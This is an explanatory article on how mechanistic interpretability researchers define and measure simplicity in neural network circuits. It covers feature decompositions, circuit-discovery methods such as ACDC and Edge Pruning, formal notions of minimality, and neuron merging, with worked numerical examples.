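# What it means for a neural network circuit to be simple

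## Circuits, features and the search for a good decomposition

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. They usually produce a circuit, which is a graph of parts of the network (the nodes) and connections between them (the edges), as a proposed explanation of some behaviour. They nearly always want the graph to be simple, but they have not agreed on what "simple" means. For example, a graph can have few nodes but many edges, and the graph for each behaviour can be small even when the set of graphs for the whole network is enormous.

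The circuit idea comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims, which they called speculative. First, the basic units of a network are features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single neurons. Second, weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. Third, similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top. This circuit has three nodes and two edges, and is easy to understand.

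Olah and colleagues' most thorough case was a family of neurons that detect curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, with the positive weights lying along the shape of the curve. Detectors for the opposite orientation have inhibitory weights in the same places. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set the weights by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. They also reported a long tail of smaller connections, many of which they could not explain. The circuit they drew included only the strong connections, so some of its simplicity came from leaving out the weaker ones.

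In *Zoom In*, an edge joins two nodes only if they are in adjacent layers. That rule does not apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position. The stream starts as a learned vector for the token (the embedding), every layer adds a vector to it, and a final linear map turns it into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added. Researchers say that a part of the model "reads" from the stream when it applies a linear map to it and "writes" to the stream when it adds a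 vector to it.

Each layer contains two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions: as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out, a head reads from the current position and all earlier ones and writes into the current one. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) reads only the current position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave aside a normalisation step and write what the block adds to the stream as

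Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the stream vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The formula becomes easier to read one hidden unit at a time. Hidden unit i owns one row of W₁, its read vector rᵢ, and one column of W₂, its write vector wᵢ. Its activation is

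aᵢ = σ(rᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and it adds aᵢwᵢ to the stream. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and h = (2, 1, 0). A unit with read vector (1, −1, 0), no constant and write vector (0, 0, 3) has activation 2 − 1 = 1, so it adds (0, 0, 3) and the stream becomes (2, 1, 3). Had h been (1, 2, 0), the sum would have been −1, ReLU would have made it zero, and the unit would have added nothing. The unit therefore tests whether the first coordinate exceeds the second, and puts the result in the third.

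Because the stream is a running sum, a unit in any later layer can read what unit i added. A later unit j receives i's activation multiplied by rⱼ · wᵢ. Elhage and colleagues call such products, which exist between any two layers, virtual weights. They also point out how many units share the stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model there are 100 times as many units below as there are dimensions to carry their output, and 100 times as many above that can read it. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP blocks than with heads, and for most of that paper they study models without MLP blocks.

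### Features and superposition

Hidden neurons are an obvious choice of node because the architecture already defines them, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single edge between them represents what Olah and colleagues count as 25 connections, which can't be considered separately. A graph of such neurons may be small and still explain very little.

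Researchers have therefore turned to features as nodes. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, usually a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on related behaviour. One example is a direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They warn that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

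The definition of a feature is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three working definitions without committing to any of them, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still found a satisfying formal definition elusive. This matters for counting nodes, because a count requires some agreement about whether something is one node or two.

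Superposition is the leading explanation of why neurons and features don't correspond one to one. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, it stored additional features in overlapping directions, despite some interference between them.

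A geometric example shows why it matters that features are rare. If five features are represented by arrows of length 1 spaced evenly round a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, each neighbour gives a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes the false signals but lowers the true one to 0.69. When two features with a third between them are both active at strength 1, the middle one reads 0.62. It is still positive after the subtraction, so the output includes a feature that is not present. These errors are tolerable only if features seldom occur together.

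*Zoom In* had already described a case of this in a real network. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

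### Tools for taking a network apart

If features overlap, someone has to separate them before drawing a graph. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small additional network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites an activation vector h as

h ≈ Dz

where the columns of D are a dictionary of learned directions, usually several times more numerous than the dimensions of h, and z says how strongly each one is present. Training rewards two things at once, an accurate reconstruction and a z that is almost entirely zeros. An invented example: the stream at the word "Paris" might come out as 4 times a "capital city" direction plus 3 times a "France" direction, with thousands of other entries at zero.

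An SAE describes a vector at one place in the network but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder describes that step for an MLP block. Like an SAE, it has a wide, mostly inactive middle layer, but researchers train it to predict the block's output from its input. One of its features might detect "France" and "capital" together in the input and write "Paris" to the output, doing in one interpretable node what the original block does with many hidden units. Both methods introduce error, so a graph of their features only approximates the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4, its performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

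To find out which nodes matter, researchers use ablation. They replace a node's activation with another value, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the node's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input, and the size of the resulting circuit depends partly on this choice. For example, a hidden unit's activation might be about 5 whatever the text. Setting it to zero may wreck the output, because later layers depend on that constant, so the unit looks important. Setting it to its mean changes almost nothing, so the unit is left out of the circuit. Using its value from another input also changes almost nothing, because this method only detects information that differs between the two inputs. Researchers might run a model on "The capital of France is", but give one attention head the activation it had on "The capital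 of Poland is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Warsaw, the head carries information about the country.

### One behaviour or the whole network

Most published circuits explain one behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a circuit as the path through a model's heads and MLP blocks that computes some behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and raise its score. These two heads and the edge between them suffice in that model, but the mechanism is more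 complicated in larger ones.

Even "one behaviour" can mean two things. Barez and colleagues distinguish task-level circuits, which must work across a whole dataset, from query-level circuits, which explain the output on a single prompt.

A decomposition is a set of nodes and edges that together describe everything the network does, which makes it more ambitious than a single circuit. Each circuit is a selection from that set. Sharkey and colleagues treat decomposition as the first step of reverse engineering, before describing what the parts do and testing those descriptions, and ask how to carve a network "at its joints". Neurons, heads and layers do not seem to be the right parts, because heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, and some representations appear to extend over several layers.

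Simplicity in a circuit can conflict with simplicity in the decomposition it is built from. Sharkey and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an SAE's dictionary is made larger and sparser until it has one entry for every data point. Suppose a network sees objects in 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 sizes, which makes 1,000 kinds of object. A dictionary with one entry per kind needs only one active node for any input, the smallest possible query-level description. A dictionary with one entry for each colour, each shape and each size needs three active nodes per input but only 30 entries in all. For the task of naming the colour, the 30-entry dictionary gives a circuit with 10 input nodes, while the 1,000-entry dictionary gives one with 1,000. Judging by single inputs alone would favour the larger dictionary, even though it only memorises the objects.

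### Why simplicity, and which kind

Researchers want small graphs because people cannot read large ones. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, says that decomposition lets researchers reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Small graphs are also easier to test. Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, and that for a small enough circuit these predictions can be worked out mathematically. They accepted the drawback that statements about circuits cover far less than statements about the whole model.

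The other reason is the hope that trained networks really have a sparse structure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be noisily simulating a much larger network with sparse connections. If so, a sparse graph of features would describe the network more accurately than the dense graph of neurons, and simplicity would be evidence that the researcher had found the right parts. Their toy network has this structure, but they built its data from sparse features, so it shows only that the idea is possible. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity tracks interpretability once it is optimised hard, and the 1,000-entry dictionary above illustrates their concern. The practical reason holds whether or not networks have this structure. But a small, readable graph may still be wrong about the network, so researchers test circuits for faithfulness as well as size.

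A circuit can be simple by several criteria. The most obvious is having few nodes, and the next is having few edges, since a reader has to follow every connection, though there is no settled way to count either. The third is that no two nodes do the same job, which fails if two features both detect "France" and feed the same later parts. The fourth is reuse, so one "France" feature that serves questions about capitals, food and football is better than a separate copy for each. The last is a short description, measured in the bits needed to write the graph down in an agreed language. By that measure, a graph with a thousand edges that all follow one rule can be simpler than a graph with fifty edges that follow no rule.

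## Counting nodes and edges

The first two criteria, few nodes and few edges, fit into one optimisation problem. Let C be a subgraph of the network's full graph, with N(C) nodes and E(C) edges, and let L(C) be its loss on the task when researchers ablate everything outside it. Among all subgraphs whose loss is at most some target ε, the simplest is the one with the lowest

cost(C) = N(C) + λE(C)

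The number λ is the price of an edge, measured in nodes. At λ = 0.5, two edges cost as much as one node.

The weight λ given to each edge, relative to a node, can decide which of two circuits is simpler. Suppose four early nodes in a network supply information to four late ones, both directly and through a hub node. One subgraph keeps the direct connections and drops the hub, so it has 8 nodes and 4 × 4 = 16 edges. Another sends everything through the hub, so it has 9 nodes and 4 + 4 = 8 edges. Suppose both meet the loss target. At λ = 0.1 the weighted total is 9.6 for the direct circuit and 9.8 for the hub circuit, so the direct circuit is simpler. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 16 and 13, so the hub circuit is simpler. The ranking flips at λ = 1/8. The right choice of λ depends on whether people find it harder to keep track of nodes or edges, which can't be determined from the network itself.

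Most researchers count only nodes or only edges, which avoids having to decide how to weigh one against the other. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count edges. They fix the share of edges to remove, then look for the subgraph whose predictions stay closest to the full model's. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Another common measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. The two measures can disagree, since a subgraph may give the right answer a higher score than the full model does, which counts as an improvement in logit difference but as an error under KL divergence.

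### What counts as a node

A circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this behavior by hand to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

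Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted the same circuit more finely. They gave each attention head separate nodes for its query, key, value and output, and kept each MLP block as one node. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can see. It attends to the positions whose keys match the query and copies values from them.

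| Unit of counting | Whole network | IOI circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 26 | 18% |
| Query, key, value and output nodes | 576 | 104 | 18% |
| Edges, with heads split and MLP blocks included | 32,923 | 1,041 | 3.2% |

The total of 32,923 edges follows from the architecture. A head in the sixth layer can read from the input embedding and from the 12 heads and one MLP block in each of the five layers below, which makes 66 sources. Adding up such connections over the whole network gives 11,611 edges if each head is a single node. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, and including the short edges inside each head, nearly triples the total for the same network to 32,923.

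The circuit's count of 1,041 edges also depends on a convention. Wang and colleagues' diagram showed arrows between groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues replaced each arrow with edges from every head in one group to every head in the other. They also had to decide which edges to count in another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes phrases like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The published description included all the early connections to certain heads' queries. Those would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLP blocks, which gave a total of 262.

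None of these counts includes the hidden units inside an MLP block. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them, so counting the units in even one block would add more nodes than the rest of the IOI circuit contains.

The count also depends on how token positions are treated. A hidden unit that matters at three words of a sentence can count as one node or three. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) counts positions separately when all its sentences follow one template, and otherwise adds up a node's effects over all positions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) always counts positions separately, so each node it counts is a unit at a particular position.

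Conmy and colleagues merged positions to save computing time, but this lost some information. One of their test cases was a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had found that one head in this model does different jobs at two positions. The merged graph shows that head as a single node, so nobody could discover the two jobs from the graph alone. The count is smaller because two functions share one node, which is the same problem that polysemantic neurons cause.

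### What counts as an edge

An edge can be a weight in the network or an effect that researchers measure on particular inputs. Suppose hidden unit j receives input from unit i through a virtual weight of 2 and from unit k through a virtual weight of 0.1. A researcher compares two prompts. Unit i has the same activation on both, while k's activation differs by 30, so i contributes nothing to the difference in j's input and k contributes 3. A researcher who counts large weights would keep the edge from i and drop the one from k, while one who counts measured effects would do the opposite.

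Weights don't depend on the input, so a graph of weights describes the network on every prompt. But almost no weight in an ordinary trained network is exactly zero, so a count of nonzero weights includes nearly every possible edge. The count is small only in networks trained to have mostly zero weights. For ordinary, dense networks, researchers count measured effects instead, and the graph then describes only the prompts they used.

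Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of an edge from node u to node d by multiplying three numbers: the change in u between the two prompts, the change in d per unit of u, and the change in the model's output per unit of d. If these are 2, 0.5 and 3, the edge has an effect of 3. They keep edges whose effect is above a threshold. When u also influences d through an intermediate node, they subtract that part to avoid counting the same influence twice. Arora and colleagues found that direct effects, which exclude that part, picked out better edges than total effects, which include it.

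Listing a circuit's nodes without specifying its edges also inflates its size, because every connection between the nodes is then counted. Heimersheim and Janiak listed eight heads for the Python model. The circuit has 464 of the model's 1,377 edges if it includes every connection between those heads, but 37 if it includes only the edges they thought most important. Conmy and colleagues found that the smaller version fits the full model worse, with a KL divergence of 1.1 compared with 0.83 for the larger one.

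### Searching for small circuits in dense models

A graph with 32,923 edges has 2 to the power 32,923 possible sets of edges, too many to try. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automated the search that researchers had been doing by hand. It needs one set of prompts that produces the behaviour and another that doesn't. For IOI, the Second set has sentences with three different names, so no name is the obvious answer.

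ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value passing along each edge with the value from the second set of prompts. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.30. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.32, ACDC removes it. If removing the next edge would then raise the divergence from 0.32 to 0.40, ACDC keeps that edge.

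ACDC keeps an edge only if it lowers the divergence by at least the threshold τ, so in effect it makes one greedy pass at minimising the divergence plus τ times the number of edges. It sets no limit on the total divergence, and twenty removals that each add 0.04 will add 0.8 in total. On the Python task, τ = 0.095 gave a circuit of 34 edges with a divergence of 1.2, and τ = 0.005 gave one of 258 edges with a divergence of 0.33. A circuit's edge count is therefore uninformative unless its divergence is reported too.

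Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits found by hand. On the task with years, it kept 68 edges, all among the 262 in the manual circuit. On IOI, one run found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' manual circuit. A lower threshold gave 443 edges and included several heads that the manual analysis had not reported.

The results also depend on details unrelated to the network. In one case they changed with the order in which ACDC visited the edges. On the Python task, at one threshold, ACDC kept 98 edges when it used activations from the second set of prompts and 177 when it used zeros. It also tends to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found such heads in the IOI circuit, but ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds, and never when it was maximising the logit difference. Its circuits are small partly because they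 leave out parts that work against the behaviour.

ACDC tests every edge separately, which makes it slow on large models. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all the edges at once. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, called a mask, and the node at its end receives

z × (normal activation) + (1 − z) × (activation from the altered prompt)

An edge with mask z works normally at z = 1 and is fully ablated at z = 0. The network's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent changes the masks to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, every mask becomes 0 or 1. In an ordinary transformer, all nodes read the same running sum, so edges can't be turned down separately. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore kept a list of all earlier outputs and let each node add up its own mixture, which takes more memory.

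On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges. Edge Pruning removed 98.8% of the model's edges, and ACDC removed 96.8%. With 400 example prompts, ACDC took more than 11 hours and Edge Pruning took 49 minutes.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained an instruction, they found a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3,872,820. It answered 79.25% of the test questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, the circuit had 1,464 edges and scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

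Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit also happens to have 1,041 edges. That is 3.2% of the edges in its graph, compared with 0.03% for the CodeLlama circuit. By percentage the CodeLlama circuit looks over a hundred times simpler, but a reader has just as many edges to follow. Bhaskar and colleagues managed to examine only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit by hand. Its accuracy also overstates how well it matches the full model, since the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the questions.

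### Circuits of features and hidden units

Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features instead of heads and MLP blocks. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

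For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference would change if that feature took its value from a sentence with "athletes" in place of "athlete". They used gradients because running the network again for every feature would take too long. They kept the features with effects above a threshold and replaced the others with their averages. Their faithfulness score is 0 when everything takes its average value and 1 for the full model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, but with neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to account for half.

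That comparison favours features for two reasons. One is the error nodes, which Marks and colleagues added to capture whatever the SAEs failed to reproduce. An error node adds one to the count, just as a feature node does, but it carries a whole vector rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues say that error nodes cannot be fairly compared with neurons, and performance fell severely when they removed the ones for the residual stream. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes also create a bad incentive. A worse SAE leaves more of the information to the error node, so the circuit can look faithful with few features.

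The other reason is that they defined neurons as coordinates of the vectors that pass between parts of the network, such as the output of an MLP block. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside the block, before the matrix W₂ mixes them. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors using single units for single purposes, but nothing similar favors using single output coordinates that way. On the same kind of agreement task in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

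Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each unit's importance. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those units removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. This is a tiny fraction of the model's hidden units, which number 458,752 at every token position. The circuit is about as sparse as the SAE circuits they tested on the same model, and it needs no error nodes. The count excludes the attention heads, which go on working as usual.

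The edge count is far less encouraging. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important hidden units, which have about 500,000 possible connections, and removed the weakest connections. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. For a circuit with at most 1,000 nodes and 100,000 edges, the cost formula gives at most 1,000 + 100,000λ, and the edge term is larger than the node term when λ is above 0.01. Anyone who counts an edge as even a fiftieth of a node would call this graph dense, although the paper's title calls such circuits sparse.

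For one prompt, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons as nodes. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to cluster them.

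### Four notions of minimality

Researchers often call a circuit minimal without proving that no smaller circuit would work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal". All four require a faithfulness test that a circuit either passes or fails.

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it passes and contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail.
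- It is locally minimal if it passes and the removal of any single part makes it fail.
- It is subset-minimal if it passes and the removal of any group of parts, large or small, makes it fail.
- It is cardinally minimal if it passes and no circuit with fewer parts anywhere in the network passes.

Their example is a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It combines six nodes by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two equal values cancel, so x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0. The nodes are

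v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, so the output is x₂. A circuit passes if it outputs x₂ for every input.

The set of all six nodes is quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ makes the output 0. It is not locally minimal, because removing v₆ has no effect. Hadad and colleagues use the set of v₁ to v₅ as their example of quasi-minimality, but that set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five nodes changes the output.

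The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is also locally minimal. Removing v₁ makes it output 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ makes it output x₁ ⊕ x₂. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves the output unchanged, because they cancel each other, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂ and neither node alone outputs x₂. It still has twice as many nodes as necessary. The only cardinally minimal circuit is {v₁}, which the cost formula selects when it doesn't count edges.

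The stronger notions take much more work to verify. The definition of each notion determines how many removals someone would have to test. One example is a circuit of 26 heads out of 144, the size of the IOI circuit, that has already passed the faithfulness test.

| Notion | Further tests needed to verify it |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at most 26 |
| Locally minimal | 26 |
| Subset-minimal | about 67 million |
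| Cardinally minimal | about 8 × 10²⁷ |

The third figure is the number of ways to remove one or more of the 26 heads, and the last is the number of sets of fewer than 26 heads that can be chosen from the whole model.

Finding a circuit is a separate problem from verifying one. Hadad and colleagues show that a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the number of parts. With 1,000 parts in a fixed order, the search starts by removing the first 500. If the rest still passes, it removes more, and if the rest fails, it puts some back. After about ten tests, it finds a part whose removal turns a pass into a failure. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires going through all the parts repeatedly until no more can be removed, which can take up to about a million tests for 1,000 parts. ACDC goes through them only once, so an edge it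 keeps early on may become removable later, and its circuits may not even be locally minimal.

None of these searches guarantees subset-minimality in general. But suppose the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Then a single greedy pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit, and verifying that a circuit with 26 heads is subset-minimal takes 26 further tests instead of 67 million. The test is not monotonic for the XOR network, because {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, monotonicity holds for a stricter test that requires the circuit to stay faithful whatever values the excluded parts take within a suitable range. This is because adding a part to the circuit sets that part to its normal value, a value the circuit already had to tolerate.

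When the test is monotonic, blocking sets can also help find a cardinally minimal circuit. A circuit that lacks every part in a blocking set fails the test, so a faithful circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. If the blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}, a faithful circuit needs at least two parts, and {a, b} and {a, c} are the only candidates of that size. Finding the fewest parts that cover every blocking set is hard in the worst case, but existing solvers can often do it. Hadad and colleagues looked only for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Some circuits from the simple greedy pass met this limit exactly, so they were as small as possible.

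On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues compared an ordinary test of circuits on sampled images with a proof that covers every image within a small distance of the originals. The greedy search took a third of a second with samples and about ten minutes with proofs. Circuits averaged 12.6 neurons with samples and 15.8 with proofs, so the sampled circuits were about a fifth smaller, but only because their test was easier. Only 19% of them stayed faithful over the whole range. These were small vision networks, and current verification tools can't handle large language models.

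### Splitting a node can make a circuit minimal

Tests that remove one node at a time have another weakness, which Niels and Iván described in a post from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program. They imagine a network whose output is the sum of three nodes. Node A does the whole task correctly. The other two are constants, −1 and +1, so they cancel and the network outputs A's value.

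Removing a node here means setting it to zero. Without the +1 node, the output is 1 too low, and without the −1 node, it is 1 too high. Without A, there is no answer. Removing any one node breaks the circuit, so {A, −1, +1} is locally minimal, even though A alone would work just as well.

The same network can be described more coarsely by merging the two constants into one node, O, which always outputs 0. Removing O changes nothing, so {A, O} is not minimal. Splitting O into −1 and +1 therefore makes a non-minimal circuit minimal, even though the computation is the same. One would expect the reverse, since a finer description gives more opportunities to find something unnecessary. A further split does have the expected effect. If a new node Σ adds −1 and +1 and passes the sum to the output, the circuit is no longer locally minimal, because removing Σ alone does no harm.

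Niels and Iván made this point against the minimality test in Wang and colleagues' IOI paper. That test also checks nodes one at a time, though it lets researchers remove some other nodes first. Because it counts a large change in performance in either direction, it also oddly classifies {A, −1} as minimal, even though removing −1 would repair the circuit.

The example depends on ablation with zeros, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. But the problem remains for parts that vary and cancel. In the XOR network, v₂ and v₃ both carry x₁, so replacing just one of them with its average would still change the output. If they were merged into a single node, it would always give 0 and would clearly be unnecessary.

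Testing groups of nodes solves this, which is why Niels and Iván recommend scoring every subset. If a circuit works without O, it also works without −1 and +1 together, so splitting nodes can't make it subset-minimal. But the number of groups doubles with every extra node. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form about 67 million groups, and splitting each head into four nodes would raise that to about 2 × 10³¹.

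## Merging nodes that share downstream targets

Merging nodes can expose redundancy, as it did with the constants −1 and +1. Researchers also merge nodes to apply the third criterion, that no two nodes do the same job. This requires a definition of "the same job", and one possible definition is based on where each node sends its output.

### When a merge is exact

Suppose two nodes with activations a₁ and a₂ feed the same targets. Target j receives uⱼa₁ + vⱼa₂, where uⱼ and vⱼ are the two outgoing weights. If the second node's weights are all the same multiple of the first node's, so that vⱼ = cuⱼ for every target, then target j receives

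uⱼa₁ + cuⱼa₂ = uⱼ(a₁ + ca₂)

One node that carries a₁ + ca₂ and has the first node's outgoing weights can therefore replace both nodes. For example, suppose the outgoing weights are (2, −1, 4) and (6, −3, 12), so c = 3. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, the merged node carries 7 and the targets receive 14, −7 and 28, the same as before. The merge is exact on every input, whatever the two nodes compute.

Merging two nodes saves more when they share more targets. If each node has three inputs of its own and both feed the same 10 targets, the graph has 26 edges, 6 coming in and 20 going out. After the merge it has 16, with 6 coming in and 10 going out. The merge removes one node and 10 edges, which lowers the cost in the formula by 1 + 10λ.

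The network usually doesn't contain the merged node. If the two original nodes are ReLU units, the merged node is the sum of two ReLUs. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which no single ReLU unit can compute because its output is flat on one side.

One real hidden unit can replace two only if their incoming weights match up to a positive factor. Suppose the second unit's incoming weights and constant are both k times the first's, with k positive. Since ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z), the second activation is always k times the first. A single unit with the first unit's incoming weights and constant, and with outgoing weights uⱼ + kvⱼ, can then replace both. The original outgoing weights, uⱼ and vⱼ, need not be proportional. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) uses this fact to shrink networks by merging neurons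 whose incoming weights have similar directions. When the directions are identical, merging doesn't change the network's output.

A negative k does not work for ReLU, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, so the merge leaves a linear term behind. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) excludes trivially reducible ReLU networks, but the networks that remain can still contain pairs of units with opposite incoming weights. Whether two units can merge depends on the nonlinearity as well as the weights. For tanh, an S-shaped function that some older networks use, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so two units with exactly opposite incoming weights and constants can become one, as *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) explains. But tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), so two tanh units can't merge this way if one's incoming weights and constant are twice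 the other's.

One merge can make another possible. Suppose units p and q always have the same activation. Unit A receives their activations with weights 2 and 1, and unit B with weights 1 and 2. The read vectors of A and B point in different directions, but each unit receives 3 times the shared activation, so A and B are duplicates if their constants match. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) extends this to a whole network by requiring nodes in the same group to have the same activation function and receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer.

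Training rarely produces exact matches, so practical methods accept approximate ones. *DeepAbstract* (2020) compares activations instead of weights. If two ReLU neurons have nearly equal activations on every input in a dataset, it deletes one and adds that neuron's outgoing weights to the other's. This can find duplicates whose weights look quite different, but the merge may not be accurate on inputs outside the dataset. A test for equal activations also misses a neuron whose activation is always exactly twice another's, although those two can be merged without error.

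### Why shared targets are not enough

Two nodes can feed the same targets but affect them differently. If the nodes have activations a₁ and a₂ and outgoing weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first target receives a₁ + a₂ and the second receives a₁ − a₂. The targets receive 4 and 2 when a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, but 4 and −2 when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. A merged node could not reproduce both cases, because it could send each target only a fixed multiple of its activation, so the second target would receive the same value whenever the first received 4.

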